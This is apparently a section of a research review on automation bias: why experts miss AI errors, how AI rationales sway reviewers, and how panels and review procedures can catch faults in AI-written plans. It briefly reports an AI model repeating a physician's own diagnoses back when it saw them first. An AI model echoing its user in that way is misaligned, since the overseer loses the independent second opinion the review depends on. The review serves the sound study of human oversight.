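People may defer to any adviser, human or machine. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the adviser being an AI. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. The mark was always wrong, because the exercise deserved either 8 or 2. A list beside the exercise showed which of its five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark in a moment.

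When the mark shown to the teachers was too low, their own marks ended up 1.39 points from the fair one if the low mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 points if it was labelled as an AI's. The raw difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. Adjusting for differences between the teachers raised the estimate to 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark shown was too high, the label made no detectable difference.

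The AI label therefore added modestly to an already large error. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the mark still settled on one well over a point away from a figure they could have found by counting, although some may have had their own ideas of what was fair. A manager who wants to blame the machine for a bad approval might also have accepted the same plan from a deputy.

The teachers had about 20 years' experience on average, and the effect of the label did not vary detectably with experience. Goulas et al. attribute much of the effect to how able and responsible the teachers thought the AI grader was. But they asked about this only after the teachers had given their marks, and on average the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague. It remains unclear why the teachers deferred to the AI more on low marks.

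"Too harsh" also has no clear meaning for most plans. The closest equivalent may be a treatment plan that withholds something the patient should have. If the finding carries over, a doctor would be slower to question such a plan when an AI had written it.

### Does knowing about AI help?

Experience with AI might matter more than experience of the job. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, while those who knew a little trusted it too much, probably because they overestimated how much they understood. The effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the pattern may not hold for professionals judging work in their own field.

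The Greek data fit the rising part of this curve. Among teachers who rated their technological skills highly, the AI label widened the gap between the mark they gave and a fair, higher mark by 0.49 points. Among the other teachers, its effect was small and could have been zero. The label also had a clear effect on teachers under 51 and on those with a master's degree or doctorate. Goulas and colleagues urge caution about such comparisons because some groups' uncertainty ranges overlap.

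These results can't show whether over-trust falls again among people who know a great deal, because the researchers split the teachers into two groups, and with two groups a steady rise looks the same as a rise followed by a fall. Confidence with technology also differs from knowledge of AI, so some of the confident teachers may be the people Horowitz and Kahn had in mind, who know less than they think.

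In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians recruited in Pakistan. Each had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received its recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

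Physicians who received only unchanged answers scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some wrong ones. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If these averages cover all six cases, as they appear to, the effect of a wrong answer was about twice the difference between the groups, because only three of the second group's cases had wrong answers. If that group's first-choice accuracy was 90.5% on the three sound cases, it must have been about 62% on the other three.

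These physicians still showed automation bias after twenty hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't establish whether the training helped. It also provides no evidence for the idea of a peak, in which a little training makes people worse.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) recorded whether reviewers ended up wrong and also whether they noticed the problem on the way, which marks and diagnoses alone don't show. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first scored each video alone, then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores. The instructions warned them that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify rather than copy.

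The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores for the videos with wrong ones, each at least two points off on a five-point scale. After dropping unclear cases, they analysed 26 of these errors.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's sound scores. They caught larger errors more often, detecting 29% of the scores that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. They also caught more of the scores that were too generous (51%) than too harsh (40%). The Greek teachers had also been slower to correct an AI that scored too harshly, though the videos contain only nine generous errors and 17 harsh ones to compare.

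Experts changed their own score in only 21% of cases with a planted error. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a problem without revising their rating. This is less worrying than it sounds, because an expert who had already recorded a sensible score had no reason to change it when the AI's score was wrong. A manager reviewing a plan, however, approves the impossible bus timetable if they notice it and change nothing.

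The experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's genuine scores, although a second look alone might have helped. In one biology video, the narrator put the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Their expertise was in teaching, and catching this error required knowledge of biology. Similarly, a plan that combines medicine, transport and flood risk can easily contain errors outside its reviewer's field.

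### Editing a fluent draft

Replying to patients is closer to plan review, because the doctor reads a finished text and then edits it or sends it as it is. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the replies contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians edited out the errors before "sending" the replies, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

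*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reported that most of the physicians missed critical mistakes. They were practising doctors reading short texts on familiar subjects, and more than one draft in five was wrong. Errors would probably be harder to catch in a long plan where they are rarer.

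Reviewers detected missing elements about as often as wrong statements, which is surprising if missing elements are the hardest part of a plan to check. But there were only four faulty drafts, so one easy omission could have raised the detection rate for omissions. A missing element may also stand out more in a reply of a few sentences than in a plan of many pages. A doctor knows roughly what a reply about chest pain should include and has few places to look for it.

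*For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, takes the opposite view. It concludes from simulation studies that omissions may be particularly hard to identify, because the clinician has to recognise what is absent. Neither source settles the matter, but omissions deserve attention even if they are no harder to spot than wrong statements, because they made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in three audits of AI-written notes that Fox and colleagues cite. AI reviewers also have trouble with missing elements, which the discussion of second readers covers.

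Clinicians can do much better than the physicians in Biro's simulation. *For the record* also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition makes a different kind of mistake, such as a wrong word that makes no sense in its sentence. The clinician checking such a note has often taken part in the conversation and can compare the text with her memory of it.

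### Weaker bias in real work

Many experiments on automation bias ask people to do things they would never do at work. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that this accounts for much of the bias. They counted nine studies that found bias and four that did not. Of the studies that found it, five recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two recruited people with relevant expertise but gave them unfamiliar work. In the other three, experts did something close to their real job, and the evidence of bias was much weaker. All four studies that found no bias also gave experts work close to their real job.

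The numbers don't quite add up, since five, two and three make ten. Ziadeh and Knoche also counted studies without accounting for their size, and a small study can easily miss a real bias. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment are a clear exception to the pattern, because grading mammograms is part of their job.

The review is less reassuring about plans than about other work. Ziadeh and Knoche note that most of the studies that found automation bias involved predicting the future from incomplete information, which people find harder than judging the present. Reviewing a plan requires the same kind of prediction.

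Experts can also trust an AI too little. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access would probably have done better if they had accepted more of its answers instead of keeping to their own judgment.

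*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that looked for copying in ordinary hospital work. It involved 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report containing a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. When patients used the chatbot on their own, their appointments were 29% shorter than those of patients who didn't use it.

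Tao and colleagues trained a statistical classifier to tell the specialists' notes on these patients from their notes on the others, and it did little better than guessing. They also found no significant differences when they compared histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatment plans separately. If the specialists had simply adopted the chatbot's conclusions, the two sets of notes should have differed.

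In the trial, the researchers had the specialists read each report on the patient's phone so that they couldn't paste its text into their notes. This suggests that a simple obstacle can keep AI text out of a record, but it doesn't show what doctors would do with a draft already open on their own screen.

Tao and colleagues planted no errors, so the trial can't show how specialists treat a wrong report. The chatbot's reports may have contained few errors anyway. Its diagnoses agreed with the specialists' in 66.7% of cases, and in most of the others the specialist had left that part of the note blank. Outright disagreement ranged from 2.8% to 5.7% across histories, diagnoses and tests. This much agreement could mean that the specialists followed the chatbot or that both were right.

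### Why the results differ

The rate of AI errors could explain part of the difference. Suppose experts accept half of an AI's wrong outputs. If 30% of its outputs are wrong, as in Dratsch's experiment, those errors will make 15% of the final decisions wrong. If only 3% are wrong, the figure is 1.5%, which a trial comparing whole sets of notes would probably miss, even though the experts are just as prone to over-trust the AI. An experiment with many planted errors measures what happens when the AI is wrong, but the overall effect measured by a trial in ordinary practice also depends on how often the AI is wrong.

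Experiments may even overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect). In the studies of mammograms, breast cases, diagnoses, videos and patient messages, between a fifth and a half of the AI's outputs were wrong. But frequent errors do not guarantee vigilance. Half of the recommendations offered to the lower-scoring group of physicians in Pakistan contained planted errors, and these trained doctors still lost accuracy.

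Higher stakes should make people more careful, as Ziadeh and Knoche suggest. Mistakes in the simulations could not harm patients, and the Greek teachers' only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. But real work also brings interruptions and queues. The Chinese specialists had three or four minutes for each patient. None of these studies changed the stakes while keeping the task the same, so the effect of stakes alone is unknown.

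Access to the source material seems the most promising explanation. The advanced residents had the findings in writing, clinicians checking a dictated note can often remember the conversation, and the Chinese specialists had the patient in the room. Dratsch's radiologists had the image, but reading it was the difficult part. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Access is not always enough. The Greek teachers had a complete list of correct answers and still corrected only part of the error.

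For some faults, a reviewer may have no source to check. In the care-home plan, perhaps no document connects the four residents' oxygen with the journey. Experience can help if it includes similar events. A manager who has moved residents on oxygen before is likely to ask about cylinders, but one who has run a home for 20 years without evacuating it may not think of them.

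## How do reviewers with different qualifications judge the same proposals?

A care-home manager who has never run an evacuation can show the evacuation plan to people who know more about parts of it, such as a nurse or a transport officer. These reviewers may disagree, and someone then has to turn their opinions into one decision. The most detailed evidence on how such reviewers differ comes from a competition in which people wrote the proposals and an AI advised the reviewers.

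### The MIT Solve experiment

MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose, and its 2024 challenge on fair access to health care attracted 531 applications. For the field experiment in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues picked 48 of these at random and had 228 people decide which should advance to the next round. GPT-4 had assessed the same 48 proposals. The experiment tests how reviewers treat an AI's advice about a human's proposal, rather than how they review an AI's plan.

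The 72 experts qualified only through their connection with MIT Solve, as staff, judges or affiliates, so they knew the competition's criteria but not necessarily much about health care. The 156 community screeners were mostly business undergraduates.

All the reviewers applied the same five criteria, and a proposal had to meet every one. Three were factual: whether the project had at least a prototype, addressed the challenge and depended on technology. MIT Solve's staff regarded the other two as matters of judgment. These were whether the application was complete and understandable, and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

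Each person worked under two of three conditions, in random order. The three conditions were no AI help, AI recommendations to pass or fail the proposal on each criterion, and the same recommendations with a written rationale of about 200 words for each. A timer counted down two and a half minutes per proposal. The experiment produced 3,002 decisions.

| | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with rationale |
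|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed with the AI** | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| **Agreed when it said pass** | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| **Agreed when it said reject** | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| **Passed the proposal** | 68% | 62% | 57% |

People in the first column never saw the AI's recommendations, so 54% is how often they agreed with the AI without its influence. People who saw the recommendations overrode 27% of those given without a rationale and 25% of those given with one.

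A later conference version by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, contains the much-repeated figure that screeners with AI were "19% more likely" to side with it. The working paper's abstract, which Ethical Psychology (2025) reposted under the same title, instead gives 19 percentage points. This fits the full results, in which agreement rose from 54% without AI to 73% with a recommendation alone. The figure therefore compares people who had AI help with people who had none, and does not measure the effect of the rationale, which added only two more points overall.

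An override in this experiment was not necessarily a mistake. GPT-4 passed only 42% of the proposals because the researchers had told it to be strict and set a pass mark they call somewhat arbitrary. The organisers wanted to remove more than half of the applications at this stage.

### When a rationale changed the decision

The rationales had a small effect overall but a larger one when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a matter of judgment. Screeners overrode 56.0% of those rejections without a rationale and 44.5% with one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Without AI, people had passed 76.3% of the same proposals. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a factual criterion, screeners overrode it 17.8% of the time without a rationale and 21.1% with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

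A screener can check an application for evidence of a prototype but cannot look up whether the project is good enough. Ruth Cohen and colleagues found a similar contrast in experiments that SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) recounts. On questions from the American law school admission test, people who saw an LLM's explanation answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. They could check the explanation against the passage. On abstract visual puzzles, people who read an explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's estimate of its chance of being right. The puzzle result is less certain because the differences in recovery across the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance.

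Time may also have mattered at MIT Solve. People spent about the same time per proposal in all three conditions, although a 200-word rationale takes most of a minute to read. Anyone who read one probably spent less time on the proposal itself.

To see whether the AI improved decisions, the researchers had other MIT Solve judges score the 48 proposals for innovativeness, feasibility, impact and fit with the challenge. If screeners choose well, the proposals they pass should score higher than the ones they reject. Without AI, the gap was 0.15 to 0.26 points, depending on the criterion. It was 0.29 to 0.42 points with recommendations alone and 0.27 to 0.44 with rationales. Both groups with AI chose better than people working alone, but adding rationales did not clearly improve their choices further.

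The conference version reaches the same conclusion, but a newer version is less favourable to rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the newer version as finding that recommendations alone improve decision quality, "whereas narrative explanations do not". According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary, this version compares decisions with those of four experts. Rationales led screeners to pass fewer weak proposals but reject more good ones. Across the versions, rationales raised compliance without raising quality, but the findings differ on whether people who saw rationales still did better than people with no AI.

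Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, discussed these cases in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, a podcast from his business school. He said that when GPT-4 rejected a proposal that experts rated highly, screeners overrode the rejection about 80% of the time if it came without a rationale and 40% if it came with one. That is a much bigger drop than for rejections in general. He did not say how many proposals these figures cover, and it could be a handful, since the experiment had only 48.

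*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a separate experiment. Written explanations somewhat increased reliance on an AI's predictions but did not substantially change accuracy, regardless of how persuasive the explanations were.

### Did the experts resist?

Lane and colleagues conclude that the AI influenced experts and community screeners alike, though their detailed results are more mixed. The table shows how many percentage points the AI moved each group towards its recommendation, compared with members of the same group who had no AI.

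| GPT-4's recommendation | Experts, no rationale | Experts, with rationale | Community, no rationale | Community, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 7.4 | 2.9 | 13.5 | 16.4 |
| **Reject on a factual criterion** | 19.1 | 16.2 | 23.1 | 25.0 |
| **Reject on a matter of judgment** | 12.3 | 26.6 | 23.4 | 34.4 |

The community screeners' decisions shifted more than the experts' in all six comparisons, but only the difference for passes with a rationale was statistically significant. Experts also had less room to increase their pass rate in that comparison, because without AI they already passed about 9 percentage points more of the proposals that GPT-4 favoured than the community screeners did.

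In the last row, a rejection without a rationale moved the experts by 12.3 points on a matter of judgment, and adding a rationale roughly doubled that. Expertise in the competition seems to have given little protection against a well-written argument when no fact in the application could settle the question. Specialists in other fields also defer on such questions. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom*, gave 50 practitioners of causal inference an AI agent that argued for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. The practitioners went along with it on 86% of their analytical decisions.

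Lane and colleagues suggest that skill in questioning an AI may matter more than knowledge of the field. They report that people who clicked more often on the screen were more likely to override factual rejections that came with a rationale, but their regression doesn't clearly support this. For those proposals, more clicking went with fewer passes in all three conditions, and the rationale only weakened the link, so people who clicked a lot were no more likely to override the AI than people who clicked little.

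The quality comparison combines experts and students, so it can't show whether experts chose better proposals. Experts agreed with one another more than students did, both without AI and with bare recommendations. That is useful to an organisation that wants predictable decisions, although reviewers can agree and still be wrong.

### The same reviewer, three weeks later

Some of the disagreement between reviewers is unrelated to their qualifications, because the same person can judge the same proposal differently at different times. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate ideas in their own fields in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a recent paper by other scientists. The human idea was the same in both rounds, and the researchers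 did not know it would return.

Its average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general drift at all, despite the paper's title. The inconsistency of individuals is much clearer. On a scale where 1 means that everyone's two scores match, reliability was 0.59. The typical error in a single score was 1.585 points, and the difference between two scores contains two such errors. A change in one person's score therefore has to exceed

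$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.585 \approx 4.4$$

points before it is clearly more than noise. Professors did not rate the idea detectably higher or lower than junior researchers did.

The repeated idea also kept Zhang and colleagues from wrongly concluding that the AI's ideas had improved. Between the rounds, they used the first set of ratings to tune the system that selected the AI's ideas. The AI ideas then scored 0.29 points higher, but the repeated idea, which had not changed, rose by more. Only this human idea appeared in both rounds for everyone, so the study measures how consistently scientists rate a human's idea. Ratings of an AI's idea may be more or less consistent.

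### When a reviewer knows only part of the plan

No published experiment seems to have asked specialists and generalists to review the same AI-written lesson, care, emergency or urban plan and counted the substantive errors each group found. How closely their ratings would agree is also unknown. The closest comparison is between MIT Solve's experts and students, but both groups may have been generalists on proposals that required medical knowledge.

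Someone who knows one part of a plan well could be especially likely to miss errors in the rest. A nurse reading the care-home plan would probably start with the medicines. If that part is right, she may decide the whole plan was done carefully and trust the bus timetable too, although she has never organised transport. This is a hypothesis. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, teaching experts accepted a biology mistake, which shows that people miss errors outside their field. It does not show that they were less careful because they had found their own part sound.

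The nurse's reasoning makes sense when a person wrote the plan. Suppose that half of all authors are careful and get each part right 95% of the time, while the others get each part right 30% of the time. Before she reads anything, the timetable has a 62.5% chance of being right. Once she finds the medicines correct, the chance that the author is careful rises from 50% to 0.475 / 0.625 = 76%. The timetable's chance of being right becomes

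$$0.76 \times 0.95 + 0.24 \times 0.30 \approx 0.79$$

An LLM might get the medicines right because they are standard and the buses wrong because nobody told it how many seats they have. If its errors in different parts are unrelated, the correct medicines are no evidence about the timetable, and the chance stays at 62.5%. A nurse who reasons as she would about a human author is then overconfident by about 17 points. Errors in real AI plans are probably somewhat related, though less than a human author's, because a vague request could cause errors in several parts at once.

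Researchers could test the hypothesis by planting the same timetable error in two versions of a plan, one with the correct medicines and one with a medicine error as well. If nurses miss the timetable error more often when the medicines are correct, the correct part of the plan is misleading them.

Ideally, the nurse would say that she can't judge the timetable. People seem much less willing to do that when an AI answer is available. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline to respond. They designed the questions so that the AI's advice would be wrong. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that with AI available, the share of "I don't know" responses fell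 from 44% to 3% and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones made people decline more often, though still far less than without AI.

The advice was always wrong, so the fall in accuracy can't be used to predict accuracy in ordinary use. The fall in "I don't know" answers matters more for plans. A review form that requires a score for the whole plan makes the problem worse, because the nurse can't limit her approval to the medicines.

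### How an average hides an objection

Suppose that four people score the care-home plan out of 10, and the home approves any plan with an average of at least 6. The manager and the nurse each give it 8 and an administrator gives it 7. The transport officer gives it 3, because she alone has noticed that the buses can't take everyone in one run. The average is

$$\frac{8 + 8 + 7 + 3}{4} = 6.5$$

and the home approves a plan that would leave 24 people behind. Even if the transport officer had given it 1, the average would have been exactly 6 and the plan would still have passed. In general, with $n$ reviewers, a threshold of $t$ and an average of $m$ among the others, one reviewer can block a plan only by scoring it below

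$$nt - (n - 1)m$$

Adding two more reviewers who see no problem and give the plan 8 would lower this limit to −3, so the transport officer could not block the plan whatever score they gave. A larger panel can therefore be less safe if the extra members don't know about buses.

Averaging reviewers' scores reduces random error. If four people's scores contain independent errors of the size Zhang and colleagues measured, the error in their average is half as large, about 0.8 points. Averaging works well when reviewers have similar information and differ mainly by chance, for example over how clearly a plan is written, but badly when one of them knows something the others don't. A score of 3 could come from that reviewer or from a harsh one judging a sound plan, so whoever combines the scores needs to read the reasons for them.

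Giving the specialist's score extra weight is only a partial remedy. If the transport officer's score counted twice, the average would fall to 5.8 and the plan would fail. But the home would have to know in advance whose knowledge would matter for each plan. The next one might include enough buses but no oxygen, which the nurse would notice rather than the transport officer.

### What would a veto cost?

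The alternative is to stop approval whenever any reviewer can substantiate a fatal fault. The transport officer would point to 60 residents and 36 places, someone else would confirm the figures, and the plan would go back for correction. The other three scores would not matter until the plan was corrected. MIT Solve's ordinary screening works partly this way. A proposal fails if it misses a single criterion, and two screeners judge it separately and meet if they disagree.

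A veto also gives every reviewer a chance to stop a sound plan by mistake. If each of $n$ reviewers has a probability $f$ of reporting a fatal fault that isn't there, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If each reviewer has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a sound plan, four reviewers would stop 18.5% of sound plans and eight would stop 33.7%. Requiring reviewers to substantiate their objections reduces these false alarms. Suppose checking the evidence removes four in five false alarms but also wrongly dismisses one in ten real objections. Each of the four reviewers would then have a 1% chance of stopping a sound plan, and together they would stop 3.9% of sound plans.

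The next table applies these figures to 100 plans, 10 of which have a fatal fault that only one reviewer can see. She notices it 80% of the time, and the other reviewers' scores are high enough to keep the average above the passing mark, as in the bus example. For simplicity, the table leaves out false alarms that stop a bad plan by chance.

| Rule | Fatally flawed plans stopped, out of 10 | Sound plans stopped, out of 90 |
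|---|---|---|
| **Average of at least 6** | 0 | 0 |
| **Any objection stops the plan** | 8 | 16.7 |
| **Any substantiated objection stops it** | 7.2 | 3.5 |

If any objection is enough to stop a plan, two-thirds of the stopped plans are sound. Requiring a substantiated objection does much better. That rule is worth adopting here if approving a fatally flawed plan does more than about half as much harm as delaying a sound one, and for an evacuation it surely does far more than that. The case for the rule weakens as plans improve. If only one plan in 100 were fatally flawed, the rule would stop 0.72 flawed plans and 3.9 sound ones per 100, so a bad approval would have to do more than about five times as much harm as a needless delay to justify it.

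These figures are invented. The balance depends on the purpose of the review. A competition that wrongly rejects an unusual project may lose it for good, while a care home can usually correct its plan and review it again. No rule for combining opinions helps if every reviewer misses the fault, a risk covered in the discussion of second readers.

The person who checks an objection also needs to look at the evidence for it, not how well it is argued. MIT Solve's screeners more readily accepted a rejection on a matter of judgment when it came with a fluent rationale, and a reviewer can now ask an LLM to write an equally fluent objection to a sound plan. Counting the seats on the buses would settle the transport officer's objection, however she had worded it.

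## What can a reviewer do to find more of the errors?

A panel can act only on a fault that at least one member has noticed. Several procedures, used before, during or after reading the plan, might help a reviewer notice more. Researchers have run several good experiments on having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer, but much of the evidence for the other methods comes from work that didn't involve AI.

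### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In an independent-first review, the reviewer records a judgment before she sees the AI's output, so she has something to compare it with. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with 240 students training to be teachers. They read short classroom scenarios and chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it.

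One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. Another group saw the recommendation together with the scenario, and a third had no AI. Of the 12 recommendations, six matched the answer of an expert panel and six contained a deliberate error. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that the pupil's silence showed a lack of engagement.

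| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| **Misleading advice: plan and reason both right** | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| **Misleading advice: copied it completely** | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| **Good advice: plan and reason both right** | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, the odds of a fully correct answer were 1.9 times higher for students who judged before seeing it. They did about as well as the students with no AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse. When the advice was good, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

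Whether the procedure is worth using depends on how often the AI is wrong. Judging first gained 16.2 percentage points when the advice was misleading and lost 1.0 point when it was good. If a share $p$ of the advice is misleading, the average gain in points is

$$16.2p - 1.0(1 - p)$$

which is positive when $p$ is above about 6%. The one-point loss is uncertain, though. The confidence interval is also compatible with a loss of about 12 points, in which case judging first would pay only if more than 43% of the advice was misleading. A reviewer whose AI is nearly always right may therefore gain nothing in accuracy from the extra work.

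All the students came from one Chinese university, and they chose from lists of options instead of teaching a class or reviewing a full lesson plan. The procedure also combined several things that might have helped, such as thinking of a reason and committing to an answer, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

Independent-first review is a form of cognitive forcing, or making people think about a problem at the moment they decide. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient a quarter of the time. In those cases, people who saw its advice and explanation from the start picked the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time, compared with 27% with forcing and 49% with no AI. Forcing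 therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, others had to click a button to get it, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between these designs, so writing down an answer first may be no better than pausing. Overall, people using these designs chose the right ingredient to remove 57% of the time, compared with 56% for people without them. This implies that the designs helped when the AI was wrong but made people slightly worse when it was right. People also tended to handle wrong advice better with the designs they liked and trusted less, which could make it hard to get staff to use those designs.

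Similarly, none of the delayed-advice designs in a later study, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, significantly improved overall performance. People who asked for the advice were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

### Why judging first sometimes fails

Doctors have gained less from judging first than the student teachers did. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US physicians cases based on real patients and a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most like a treatment plan, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better. The AI scored 87% on its own, so its advice was mostly worth following. The judge-first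 group took an average of 688 seconds per case and the AI-first group took 631, a difference that could also be chance.

A trial in which the AI gradually broke down is harder to reconcile with Yan's result. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

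Judging each recording before seeing the AI's answer did not improve performance overall. In the last ten recordings, where every AI answer was wrong, the group that judged first got 52% right and the group that saw the AI's answer first got 65%. With 24 people in each group, this difference may not appear in a larger trial, but the result does not support judging first. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

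The people who judged first stayed about as accurate in their unaided answers throughout, but they gave up some correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their own answers also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's reported 96% accuracy led these participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

Recording a judgment may therefore protect a reviewer only if she also has a reason for it that she can recheck. Yan's students could reread the evidence in the scenario, but someone who hears a faint heart murmur may become less sure of it once an AI has called it normal. A care-home manager who has written "60 residents, 36 places" can recheck those numbers, so she is better protected than one who has written "seems too fast".

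Two older medical trials are sometimes cited against cognitive forcing, but neither involved AI. *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, by Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), reports a trial in which 145 medical students attended a 90-minute seminar on two common biases. More than three weeks later, they did no better than 46 students who had not attended. In cases with an easily missed second diagnosis, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for one. In cases with an uncommon diagnosis, 45% of each group found it.

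That trial tested whether students remembered and used a lesson, since nothing in the exam forced them to stop and think. Sherbino and colleagues did not assign students to groups at random. False alarms were common in both groups. In two cases with no second diagnosis, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others gave one anyway.

In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested a debiasing tool with medical professionals who were solving cases. According to AHRQ PSNet's 2019 summary of the trial, participants believed the tool worked, but it did not improve their accuracy. A reviewer's feeling that a procedure helped is therefore poor evidence that it did.

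The AI's answer can also be less independent if the AI sees the reviewer's answer first. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a later analysis of 58 cases from Everett's trial. When the AI answered after the physician, it repeated all of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. A manager who pastes her own outline into the request might therefore get it back and mistake it for a second opinion. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgment in every case before they see the AI's.

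Writing a complete alternative to a long plan would remove most of the benefit of using an LLM. A short forecast is more practical. Before opening the evacuation plan, the manager could write down how many bus runs she expects, when the last resident should arrive and which residents will be hardest to move. Nobody has shown that a short forecast works as well as a full answer, but it takes little effort to try.

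### Listing what the plan must contain

A forecast helps a reviewer find errors that contradict it, but it helps her find a missing element only if she has thought of that element. She can make missing elements easier to see by listing what the plan must contain and then looking for each item.

Reviewers should list what a plan needs to cover before they read it. *Negotiating epistemic authority in AI-assisted lesson planning* warns that novices may judge a fluent and complete lesson plan by criteria they took from the plan itself. A trainee who reads a plan with aims, examples and a quiz may check that all three are good without asking what a pupil who can't read the worksheet will do. Similarly, students and mechanics who studied incomplete diagrams of car faults largely overlooked the causes that the diagrams left out.

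Surgery provides good evidence that lists prevent omissions. In 2013 Alexander Arriaga and colleagues had 17 operating-room teams handle 106 simulated emergencies, some with a crisis checklist and some without. The teams missed 6% of the essential steps with the checklists and 23% without them. They were carrying out a procedure under pressure rather than reviewing a document, but their mistakes were also omissions.

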